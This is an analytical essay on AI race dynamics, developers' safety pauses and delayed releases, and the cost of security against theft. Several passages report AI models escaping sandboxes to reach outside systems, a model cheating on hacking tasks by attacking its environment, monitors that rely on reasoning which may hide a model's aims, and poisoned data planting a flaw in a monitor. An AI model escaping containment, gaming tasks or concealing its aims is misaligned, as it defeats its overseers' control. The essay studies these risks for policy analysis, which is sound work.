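In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the experiment with seven AI models as players. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time.

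The models did not respond consistently to their position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, much as the title of the human study would suggest. When its instructions described it as a risk-taker, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so the leaders are often the players who were already taking more risks. A related model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position.

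Some of these choices may not be strategic. When the researchers tested how well another, smaller model understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The choices also depended on small changes in the instructions. Telling a model to be a bold risk-taker instead of a very cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results are therefore weak evidence of how companies behave, or of how AI systems would behave if companies let them make such decisions.

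### Which assumptions decide the effect

Whether a smaller gap makes the leader less careful depends largely on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. If the rival will also stop at a dangerous point, a smaller gap means the leader gives up less by slowing down. But if the rival will carry on, a smaller gap makes slowing down less useful, because the rival will soon create the same danger anyway.

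Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines an extreme case in which the winner takes everything and a rival is already racing. Suppose that a catastrophe would do each player an amount of harm D, and that it is equally likely whoever deploys the AI. Waiting then doesn't reduce a player's risk, so only the prize affects the choice, and players race however large D is. Tan finds that a larger D even widens the range of cases in which players deploy an AI they expect to do more harm than good.

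Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger makes firms slow down. In their model, a leader that pauses lowers the danger because its less capable rival adds no risk until it catches up. But the benefit lasts only as long as the lead, unless the rival then stops too. If the rival never stops, theft shortens the benefit and brings the leader closer to the situation Tan describes.

The value of being first also affects how careful developers are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In the main example, they race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its research added. The companies would then take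 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts.

A leak that reached everyone immediately would have the same effect, since research would no longer put anyone ahead. Espionage rarely works like this. A thief takes the leader's findings without sharing its own, so it can still hope to win. Leaks also take time, so the leader still has a head start worth racing for. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, which most worry people who write about theft.

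The final assumption is about how quickly developers can detect and respond to a rival that speeds up. Another of Gan's models, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), separates a follower's own research from what it picks up from the leader. In this model, a follower six months behind at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. With as many chips as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

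The leader has to notice a secret advance and respond within this time. In Gan's main example, an agreement to pause is no longer worth the cost of monitoring once a country has less than about 6.9 months to respond. By this logic, a follower that mostly copies is easier to make a deal with than one that can do its own research. A theft that closes the gap, or gives the follower skills it can build on, leaves less time to respond, so it may make a joint pause harder to keep even if being level gives both sides a reason to want one.

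Aschenbrenner's version of the argument assumes that a foreign rival would not stop, that the winner would take most of the prize, and that neither side could trust an agreement. Under those assumptions, the models mostly support his conclusion that a closer rival makes the leader less careful. If the rival fears the same disaster and each side can see what the other is doing, the effect can disappear or reverse. The models don't show which set of assumptions fits the United States and China, or any two companies.

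## Whether leading developers have spent time on safety

Leading AI developers have several times kept a finished model from the public for months because they thought it might be dangerous, but they have much less often slowed work on the next one. A developer's lead depends on what it can build, whether or not it sells the result. A company that withholds one model while it trains the successor loses customers and revenue, but its rivals get no closer in capability. Only slowing development uses up the lead, though delaying a release can still make time for testing and show whether a company will give up money for safety.

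### GPT-2, the first Claude and GPT-4

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations cheaply. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

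OpenAI and its outside partners spent the time studying misuse, testing how believable people found the model's text, whether extremists could use it and whether software could recognise it. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that its detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. Readers gave that text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-sized version released in August, so releasing the full model added little danger.

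The wait did not slow OpenAI's research or keep the technology scarce. In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that OpenAI's cautious moves in this period often seemed aimed at publicity as much as at safety.

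Anthropic gave up more in 2022. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and quickly gained a large audience that Anthropic might have reached first. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, nine months to a year after training it.

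When Anthropic held back Claude, it was ahead only of the models that the public could use, so this is not a clear case of a leader sacrificing its position. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and kept it private. Anthropic was also a small research company with no product to sell, and it continued to train models throughout. It said it eventually released Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That is a sensible reason, since releasing a model no better than its competitors does little to start a race, but it also means that Anthropic's restraint ended when others caught up.

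OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day as Claude, about seven months after training it. According to the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, with help from more than 50 outside experts. OpenAI said the finished model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content. OpenAI also used those months to make the model a better product. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India during that period without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

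OpenAI's release of GPT-4 is the best example of a developer with a long lead deciding how much of it to spend on safety. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch would affect competition between developers, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure to speed up. OpenAI launched without the extra wait. Rivals then took about a year to release comparable models, and they would probably have taken longer without GPT-4 to imitate. OpenAI could therefore have waited the six months and still been first, though it could not have known this in advance.

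### Models withheld in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, a week before OpenAI planned to release a model whose weights anyone could download, Altman postponed the release to allow more safety tests. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) notes that this was the second postponement that summer. The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks late. The company had a special reason for care, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. But the model was weaker than the company's best private ones, so the delay used up none of OpenAI's lead.

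Anthropic withheld a model nearer the frontier, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model, announced on 7 April 2026, was very good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, mainly those that maintain or protect widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called the company "deliberately more conservative" about that release.

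Most customers therefore waited two to three months. Anthropic could use Mythos itself in the meantime, so the restriction lost it sales but didn't necessarily slow its progress. The restriction may even have protected Anthropic's lead, because competitors had fewer of the model's answers to copy. Competitors were still close, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview on CAISI's programming test.

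### OpenAI's first training pause

OpenAI stopped some of its development in the summer of 2026. In July it had disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had "critical" ability in cyberattacks. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. According to Axios, this may have been the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing a model's development because of cyber risk.

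OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company stopped:

1. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restarted them one at a time under new controls.
2. It paused reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.
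3. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while it tested safeguards on smaller runs.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company resumed the large run on 28 August. The paper gives no exact dates for the two-week pause, but the pause was over by 18 August, so it began by 4 August. If the hold on the large run began at the same time, it lasted at least 24 days.

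OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers from the internet and from each other, remove weak shared services and test the new barriers with simulated attacks. It moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, so this work could resume before other research. It also extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its strongest models used tools. The system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or stop the run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that the monitors partly rely on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reveal the model's real aims.

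Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the tests OpenAI published on 1 September. One test set extremely hard hacking tasks and gave the model a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden cyberattack requests disguised to get past its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research programmes, so the pause can't be the only cause.

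Axios reported the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Altman said that the safety standards had taken "some extra time", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the slowdown, so nobody outside the company knows how much later Astra came out than planned.

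OpenAI's rivals did not slow down with it. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public than OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same Intelligence Index score as Astra, about two days before Astra came out. Without the slowdown, OpenAI might have released its model first.

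### The second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the filter that blocks internet addresses and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company promised to continue the pause until it had confirmed the repair and tried again to break its own defences.

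The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* takes these dates from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, and adds that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the pause as the second in three months.

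The first pause gained OpenAI little time. The company had spent weeks strengthening the barriers between its models and the internet, but in September, less than a month after the large run restarted, a model got through them. This time OpenAI noticed, and it stopped more of its work than it had in the summer. It also tried to make the emergency measure routine, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

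OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra in early September led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A training pause can free chips for customers. Demand for Astra cannot explain the summer pause, which came before its release, and a shortage of chips would not have required new security tests in September. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman thought focusing on safety was worth its drawbacks to keep people confident that American companies were acting responsibly. The company also faced legal danger. EconoTimes reports that California sued it in November over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents had escaped from test environments.

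### How much lead the pauses cost

The two stated pauses add up to 25 days. If OpenAI's progress depended entirely on its largest run, the total would be at least 35 days (24 in the summer and 11 in September). At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a company that halts completely for 35 days ends up with a time horizon about 20% shorter than it otherwise would. OpenAI probably lost less than this, because smaller runs resumed earlier and its staff continued other research.

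The new monitoring could eventually use up more of OpenAI's lead than the pauses, because it continues after training restarts. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so the same number of chips can do only five sixths as much of that work. If all the company's progress slowed in proportion, it would lose two months of lead every year. The true figure must be lower, since monitoring does not slow every part of research.

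Anthropic pulled ahead in September with Claude Opus 5.5. The pauses may have contributed to this, but Google was also behind and had not paused. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises *People must remain in control of the future*, a post from 30 November in which OpenAI says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI was arguing for rules that would also bind its rivals, so it had a reason to stress that disadvantage.

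### Delays that the government caused

The American government caused two other delays in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers could not use them again until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes both cases in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

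Neither case is much evidence of whether a company would choose to spend its lead, since Anthropic had no choice and OpenAI was answering a request from a government that could harm it. Both show that a state can hold back a leading developer at short notice. Anthropic went 19 days without its best products, which was longer than OpenAI's September pause, but this restricted sales and did not stop training. The Astra slowdown in August was different. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

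### Shorter tests as rivals caught up

By 2024 OpenAI had lost the long lead it had with GPT-4, and its staff began to complain about rushed testing. It launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the *Washington Post* article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* reported that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. Staff had sent invitations to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

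In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had cut the time testers were given from months to days. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) repeats the newspaper's finding that some testers had less than a week to check an important new model. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

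| OpenAI model | Position at release | Reported time for safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About a year ahead | Six months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Google and Anthropic roughly level | One week for catastrophic risks |
| o3, April 2025 | Google and Anthropic roughly level | Less than a week for some testers |

This is the best evidence from the record that a smaller lead means less safety work. The fall from six months to a week is far too large to be an accident of reporting, and people inside the company blamed competition. But the six months for GPT-4 include research and improvements to the model, while the later figures cover particular tests. GPT-4o was also not much more capable than GPT-4, so testers had fewer new things to look for. OpenAI had also begun using automated tests, which it said could keep up with more frequent releases.

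The rivals that closed the gap were also American companies doing their own research, so OpenAI would have been in a close race in 2024 even if foreign spies had stolen nothing. A rival that caught up through espionage might affect a launch date in the same way.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 does not fit the trend. It stopped training twice even though several competitors were within weeks of it, closer than anyone had been when it tested GPT-4 for six months. A visible accident seems to have influenced the company more than the size of its lead did. The Hugging Face incident had harmed an outside company, and OpenAI could not dispute the failure, whereas the testers of 2024 and 2025 were worried about dangers they might not find.

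### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and surprised many people with how close a Chinese company had come to the leading developers. A week later, Altman called R1 impressive and said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. OpenAI launched a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. TweakTown's *Sam Altman backpedals on release of o3* describes the launch as a quick response to DeepSeek.

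The dates do not support that. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman thanked the outside researchers who tested o3-mini and said it would be ready in about two weeks. It arrived on schedule. Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, may be a better example. OpenAI launched it to its highest-paying customers on 2 February but published the safety report on 25 February, when it offered the tool more widely. Nobody has shown that R1 caused OpenAI to launch the tool before publishing the report, or to skip a test.

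R1 is still the closest thing to a real test of the argument about theft. OpenAI said at the time that it had signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, so copying may have helped to narrow the gap. OpenAI responded by promising to go faster, but there is no known safety test, pause or safety research project that it had planned before R1 and abandoned afterwards.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

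Developers have also changed their rules so that how cautious they are depends on what rivals do. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let itself adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may do so only if the overall risk does not rise. OpenAI also promised to confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. Anthropic had added a similar clause to its policy in October 2024.

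The reasoning behind such clauses is that another dangerous model adds little harm when a similar one is already available. Theft could trigger OpenAI's clause if someone released the stolen model without safeguards, because OpenAI could then argue that its own restrictions no longer prevented much harm. A spy agency using the stolen model in secret would not trigger the clause, which applies to models that a rival has released.

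Some developers went further in their early policies and promised to halt development if dangerous capabilities appeared before the safeguards were ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such commitments. Anthropic made one in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped it in February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

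Anthropic has a policy that applies the argument about leads. According to *TIME*'s *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company still promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If theft wiped out Anthropic's lead, the promise would no longer apply. The same would be true if an American competitor caught up, and several are usually only weeks behind. The condition may therefore seldom be met, although Anthropic's leaders decide whether it is.

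Anthropic's reason has some force, since a company that stops alone gains little time if others soon overtake it, and it loses influence over what happens next. Many of its competitors' employees agree. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition saying that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". But OpenAI paused part of its training alone that summer and remained among the leaders, so a short pause is evidently possible without losing that position, though a long one may not be.

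Money may have influenced Anthropic too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, though another investor found his warnings credible. Critics were not persuaded by the company's explanation. In a statement published on 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers cited the February decision as evidence and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories did not all object for the same reason, since some want AI to develop faster.

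### Where theft entered the decisions

When developers waited, they usually feared what users might do with the model or what the model might do by itself. With the first Claude, Anthropic also worried about speeding up the development of more capable AI. OpenAI's new barriers in 2026 were meant to contain its models, although some would also make the weights harder to steal. No developer has said that it shortened a test or ended a pause because someone had stolen its work.

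The risk of theft did influence one release decision, in a way the argument does not predict. Anthropic's policy required stronger protection of the weights before the company could release a model as capable as Claude Opus 4. In May 2025, about a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the requirement. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out at the time that the standard no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic considered the remaining protection sufficient for the attackers it had in mind. Anthropic, which has close rivals, could have delayed the release until it met the wider standard, but it accepted a higher risk of theft and kept its launch date.

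Where reporters, former employees or the companies themselves have described the pressures behind a decision, none of the decisions is known to have been influenced by espionage. Espionage may have influenced others without outsiders knowing, because a developer that learned of a theft might not announce it, and the people who decide on a launch seldom explain how they weighed their competitors.

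### The record in weeks and months

The first table covers the delays that developers chose for themselves.

| Case | Position | Time | What waited | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Ahead | 38 weeks | Full release | Researchers published a copy after 27 weeks |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Ahead of public models | 9 to 12 months | Release | OpenAI launched ChatGPT first |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | About a year ahead | About 7 months | Release | None caught up |
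| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Behind OpenAI's private models | About 3 weeks | Release | No clear gain |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Ahead or level | 2 to 3 months | General release | OpenAI came close on some tests |
| Astra, 2026 | About level | Up to 27 days | Release and some development | Anthropic released an equal model two days earlier |
| OpenAI's summer pause, 2026 | About level | 2 weeks; at least 24 days for the largest run | Development | Anthropic continued |
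| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | About level | 11 days | Development | Anthropic took first place that month |

The second covers the cases in which a developer cut back or was accused of doing so.

| Case | Change | Link to a close rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | One week for tests of catastrophic risks | Launch one day before Google's conference |
| o3, 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Insiders blamed competition |
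| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Promise of earlier releases; no test known to have been dropped | Direct response |
| OpenAI's policy, 2025 | Safeguards adjustable after a rival's release | Written into the rule |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Narrower protection against theft by insiders | None stated |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | No more promise to pause alone | Stated reason |

Together, the companies held back finished models for roughly 28 to 32 months. They stopped frontier training for 25 days, or about five weeks measured by the largest run. The 28 to 32 month total overstates the time spent on safety because it includes months of ordinary product work on GPT-4 and counts twice some months when two companies were waiting at once.

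No case clearly shows a leader giving up first place for safety, but two come close. In 2022 Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, though OpenAI had the stronger model by that August. In 2026 OpenAI stopped training while Anthropic carried on, but OpenAI was not clearly ahead and soon started again. No developer has yet tried what Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt have in mind, which is to stop for several months to work on alignment before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI had a large enough lead to attempt something like it in 2023, but chose to launch instead.

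## What stronger security costs the leader

Security protects a developer's lead by preventing theft, but it also uses up part of that lead by slowing the developer's research. No developer has published a measurement of this slowdown, so the debate relies on lists of what strict security involves and on the judgement of people who have worked with it.

### Where the delay comes from

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a developer would have to do to protect its methods at each security level. Levels 1 and 2 hardly affect daily work. At level 3, staff can no longer use their own devices for AI research, and the company controls copying and screenshots. Levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation works.

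*Implications of the AI security gap*, a post by a member of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, describes the same drawbacks from a researcher's point of view. The table combines the two accounts.

| Source of delay | What strict security involves | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to models | Few people can use the newest model, and some actions need a second person | Researchers wait for approvals and can run fewer kinds of experiment |
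| Separated teams | At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the most protected areas | Researchers miss useful results from other teams |
| Vetting and staff rules | Security clearances, travel limits, and possibly housing on site | Fewer people can join a project, and the work becomes less attractive |
| Isolated data centres | No connection to the outside world and strict limits on outside software | Engineers have to check or rebuild tools they could have downloaded |
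| Limits on outgoing data | Large files cannot leave the protected network | Researchers cannot freely export detailed records of what happens inside a model |

Some of these drawbacks are hard to avoid. AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, which is difficult when teams are kept separate. A company can replace outside software with its own, but a new tool with few users tends to have more undiscovered flaws than a popular one. Protecting methods disrupts work more than protecting weights, because the company has to restrict conversations, documents and travel.

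Other burdens may be smaller than they look. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates that only a few dozen people at a company need the full details of any one breakthrough, so the strictest rules need not apply to everyone. He points out that some trading firms keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. A commenter on *Adopting new hardware will require modifying security-critical code* argues that keeping workers' projects separate can even save time, because one worker's mistake then does less damage to everyone else's work. The commenter expects this to matter more as companies use large numbers of unreliable AI workers.

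The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strict security is expensive and that it is needed to stop theft by a state. They disagreed about whether the protection is worth the cost, and about physical measures such as soundproofing, which most experts from intelligence agencies considered essential and some cybersecurity experts considered unnecessary. None of them estimated the percentage by which strict security would slow a developer.

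### How secure the leading developers are

In early 2025 Dean judged that Google might be protecting its weights at level 3, and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2. About 1,000 employees at each of these younger companies could work with the weights, which made it hard to guard against insiders. He forecast level 3 for 2026, which roughly matches the FAR.AI speaker's guess.

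The companies' own statements are less specific. In 2025 Anthropic said that its security standard protected its weights against most attackers, but not against state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's policy at that time recommended roughly level 4 for future models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement, but did not describe the company's existing security.

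The judgements available for 2026 put the leading developers at about security level 2 or 3, and there is no public proof that any has reached level 4. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, even the best current practice falls short of level 5, and developers will probably not reach it before AI automates AI research.

OpenAI's accident in September 2026, when a model in training reached a public chatbot service, also suggests that security was incomplete. Dean considers restricting fast connections out of data centres the main difficulty in reaching level 3 for weights. A connection that can carry chat messages may be too slow for terabytes of weights, but it could carry the few pages of text that contain a month's most useful secrets.

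### How long level 5 would take

Dean's forecast draws on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. The respondents largely agreed that companies would need government help to reach level 5, and most thought it would take more than six months even if the government made it a top priority. People who attend such workshops may take the threat more seriously than other experts, but a security expert told Aschenbrenner much the same. The expert thought that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its first priority, and that getting the risk below 10% would take something close to a government project.

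Protecting methods at level 5 would be harder still. Dean expected about 2,000 people at the leading company to have broad access to its secrets in 2026, and up to 1% of them, or about 20 people, to be passing secrets to China. He forecast that the company would cut the group to 200 and then to 100 during 2027, because AI systems would have taken over enough of the research to make this possible. The respondents thought a spy could plausibly remain even among 200 closely watched employees.

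### Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown

Aschenbrenner supposes, for the sake of argument, that security measures slow a company by 10%. He accepts that this might harm a company that adopts them alone, but calls it a tragedy of the commons, since the country would do better if every company accepted the delay. The country would then progress at 90% of its speed and keep that progress as an advantage over China, instead of losing the whole advantage to theft.

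If the leader in the running example works 10% more slowly and its domestic rival does not, the rival closes the two-month gap in 20 months. If both companies adopt the same security measures, the gap between them stays about the same, and only the foreign rival gains on them.

Comparing 90% with nothing makes the choice look easier than it is, because it assumes that China will steal everything at once if the companies do nothing, and that accepting the slowdown will prevent all of that theft. A 10% slowdown might provide security that stops criminals but not a state, and a theft usually erases only part of the leader's lead.

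### When security saves more time than it costs

Let d be the share of its speed that a leader gives up for security, T the number of months it does so, and M the number of months of lead a theft would cost. If security lowers the probability of a theft during that time by Δp, it saves lead time on average when

d × T < Δp × M.

If security slows the leader by 10% for 24 months, the leader loses 2.4 months. In the running example, it loses four months if its weights are stolen, so security saves time overall only if it lowers the probability of theft by more than 2.4/4, or 0.6. Cutting the risk from 80% to less than 20% would be enough, but if the risk starts at 50%, even eliminating it would not be.

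The table gives the smallest worthwhile reduction over 24 months for three sizes of theft. The smallest theft takes six months' worth of methods, and the largest eliminates a two-year lead of the kind Aschenbrenner had in mind.

| Slowdown | Lead lost to security | Theft costs 2.4 months | Theft costs 4 months | Theft costs 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 months | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
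| 5% | 1.2 months | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 2.4 months | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 4.8 months | Impossible | Impossible | 0.2 |

Aschenbrenner's reply is therefore much stronger for the leads he expected than for those of 2026. If theft would erase a two-year lead, a company should accept a 10% slowdown even if the added security lowers the probability of theft by only slightly more than 0.1. If the lead is only four months, the slowdown is worthwhile only for a very effective defence, and the defences that might stop a determined state are also the ones that slow research most. Measures that slow research less may still help if China is not yet making its greatest effort. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that it wasn't, and that American security only had to improve faster than Chinese espionage.

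The rule is too strict in some cases. If a thief succeeds despite the security, the rival ends up just behind the leader however large the gap was before, so most of the lead that security used up would have been lost anyway. Suppose that security leaves a 20% risk of theft and that any theft comes at the end of the 24 months. The risk without security then has to be about 70%, which means security has to reduce it by about 0.5 instead of 0.6. Security also uses up less of the lead if the rival makes most of its progress by copying the leader, because the rival then slows down too.

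The rule is too generous if the domestic rival continues at full speed, because that rival then limits the leader's safety time with or without the theft. In that case M is zero, and any slowdown shortens the leader's lead.

### Building security early and using it late

A leader can also lose less time by shortening the period it spends under the strictest rules. A 30% slowdown for six months takes 1.8 months off its lead, compared with 2.4 months for a 10% slowdown over two years. If a theft would take four months off the lead, the shorter slowdown breaks even if it lowers the probability of theft by 45 percentage points, rather than 60.

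This works only if the company has prepared. The think tank IFP recommends developing the tools for level 5 now, without necessarily using them all, and says that having this option does not in itself slow AI progress. Aschenbrenner expects the government to demand a security crackdown eventually, and thinks it will hurt research much more if companies start from nothing. At the critical moment, an unprepared company would have to either continue with a model that China could steal or risk losing its lead while it waited for its defences to be ready.

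Delaying stronger security makes more sense for weights than for methods. Nobody can steal the weights of a model that does not exist yet, but a method that leaks now may still be useful to a rival when that model is built.

### The effect of automated research

In the earlier example of automated research, in which AI triples the leader's speed for six months, a theft erases 18 months of lead, measured at the ordinary pace. If those six months are the last of the two-year period, the leader makes 36 months' worth of ordinary progress in that period, so a 10% slowdown sets the leader back 3.6 months. The smallest worthwhile reduction in risk falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

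But strict security may slow automated research by much more than 10%. Apollo Research warns in its post that companies might have to block or limit staff use of the newest models until they can trust those models. If this halved the leader's speed in the last six months, the total time lost would rise to 10.8 months, and security would again have to lower the risk by 0.6.

Some of this loss could already apply. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If that is right, losing all use of AI would slow Anthropic from twice its earlier speed to about 1.2 times, a 40% drop. The company could probably keep using some AI, however. The level 4 measures listed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ban coding assistants that run on outside computers, but a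 frontier developer can run its own models inside its protected network.

### Other benefits of security

Security also protects against misuse, which the rule leaves out. The leader could include it by estimating how many months of delay it would accept to keep a stolen model away from terrorists or criminals. If it would accept four, preventing the theft is worth eight months in total, and security that slows the leader by 10% over two years has to lower the probability of theft by only 0.3 to be worthwhile.

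Another danger is sabotage. According to the post from Apollo Research, an attacker who cannot get terabytes of weights out of a data centre may still be able to get corrupted training data in, because developers need large amounts of outside data. The attacker could use the corrupted data to plant a hidden flaw in the AI system that monitors a more powerful one. The developer could then spend months on safety work and reach the wrong conclusions because its monitor is flawed.

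Many of the barriers that prevent theft also keep the developer's own models from escaping, as OpenAI intended when it isolated its research computers in 2026. A company that needs those barriers anyway should count only the delay added by further measures against theft.

### How secrecy can slow safety research

If security preserves a month of the developer's lead, strict rules may reduce the safety work done in that month. The post from Apollo Research argues that security could slow safety research more than other AI research, because much safety work consists of experiments on the most capable model available, and giving many people access to that model makes it easier to steal. The author still calls the delay "a minimal price to pay" for protecting technology that could cause extreme harm.

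If strict security rules slow safety research by a fifth during the leader's six-month halt, the leader gets 4.8 months' worth of work done. That is more than the two months it would have after a theft, but less than the six it would have if nobody tried to steal anything.

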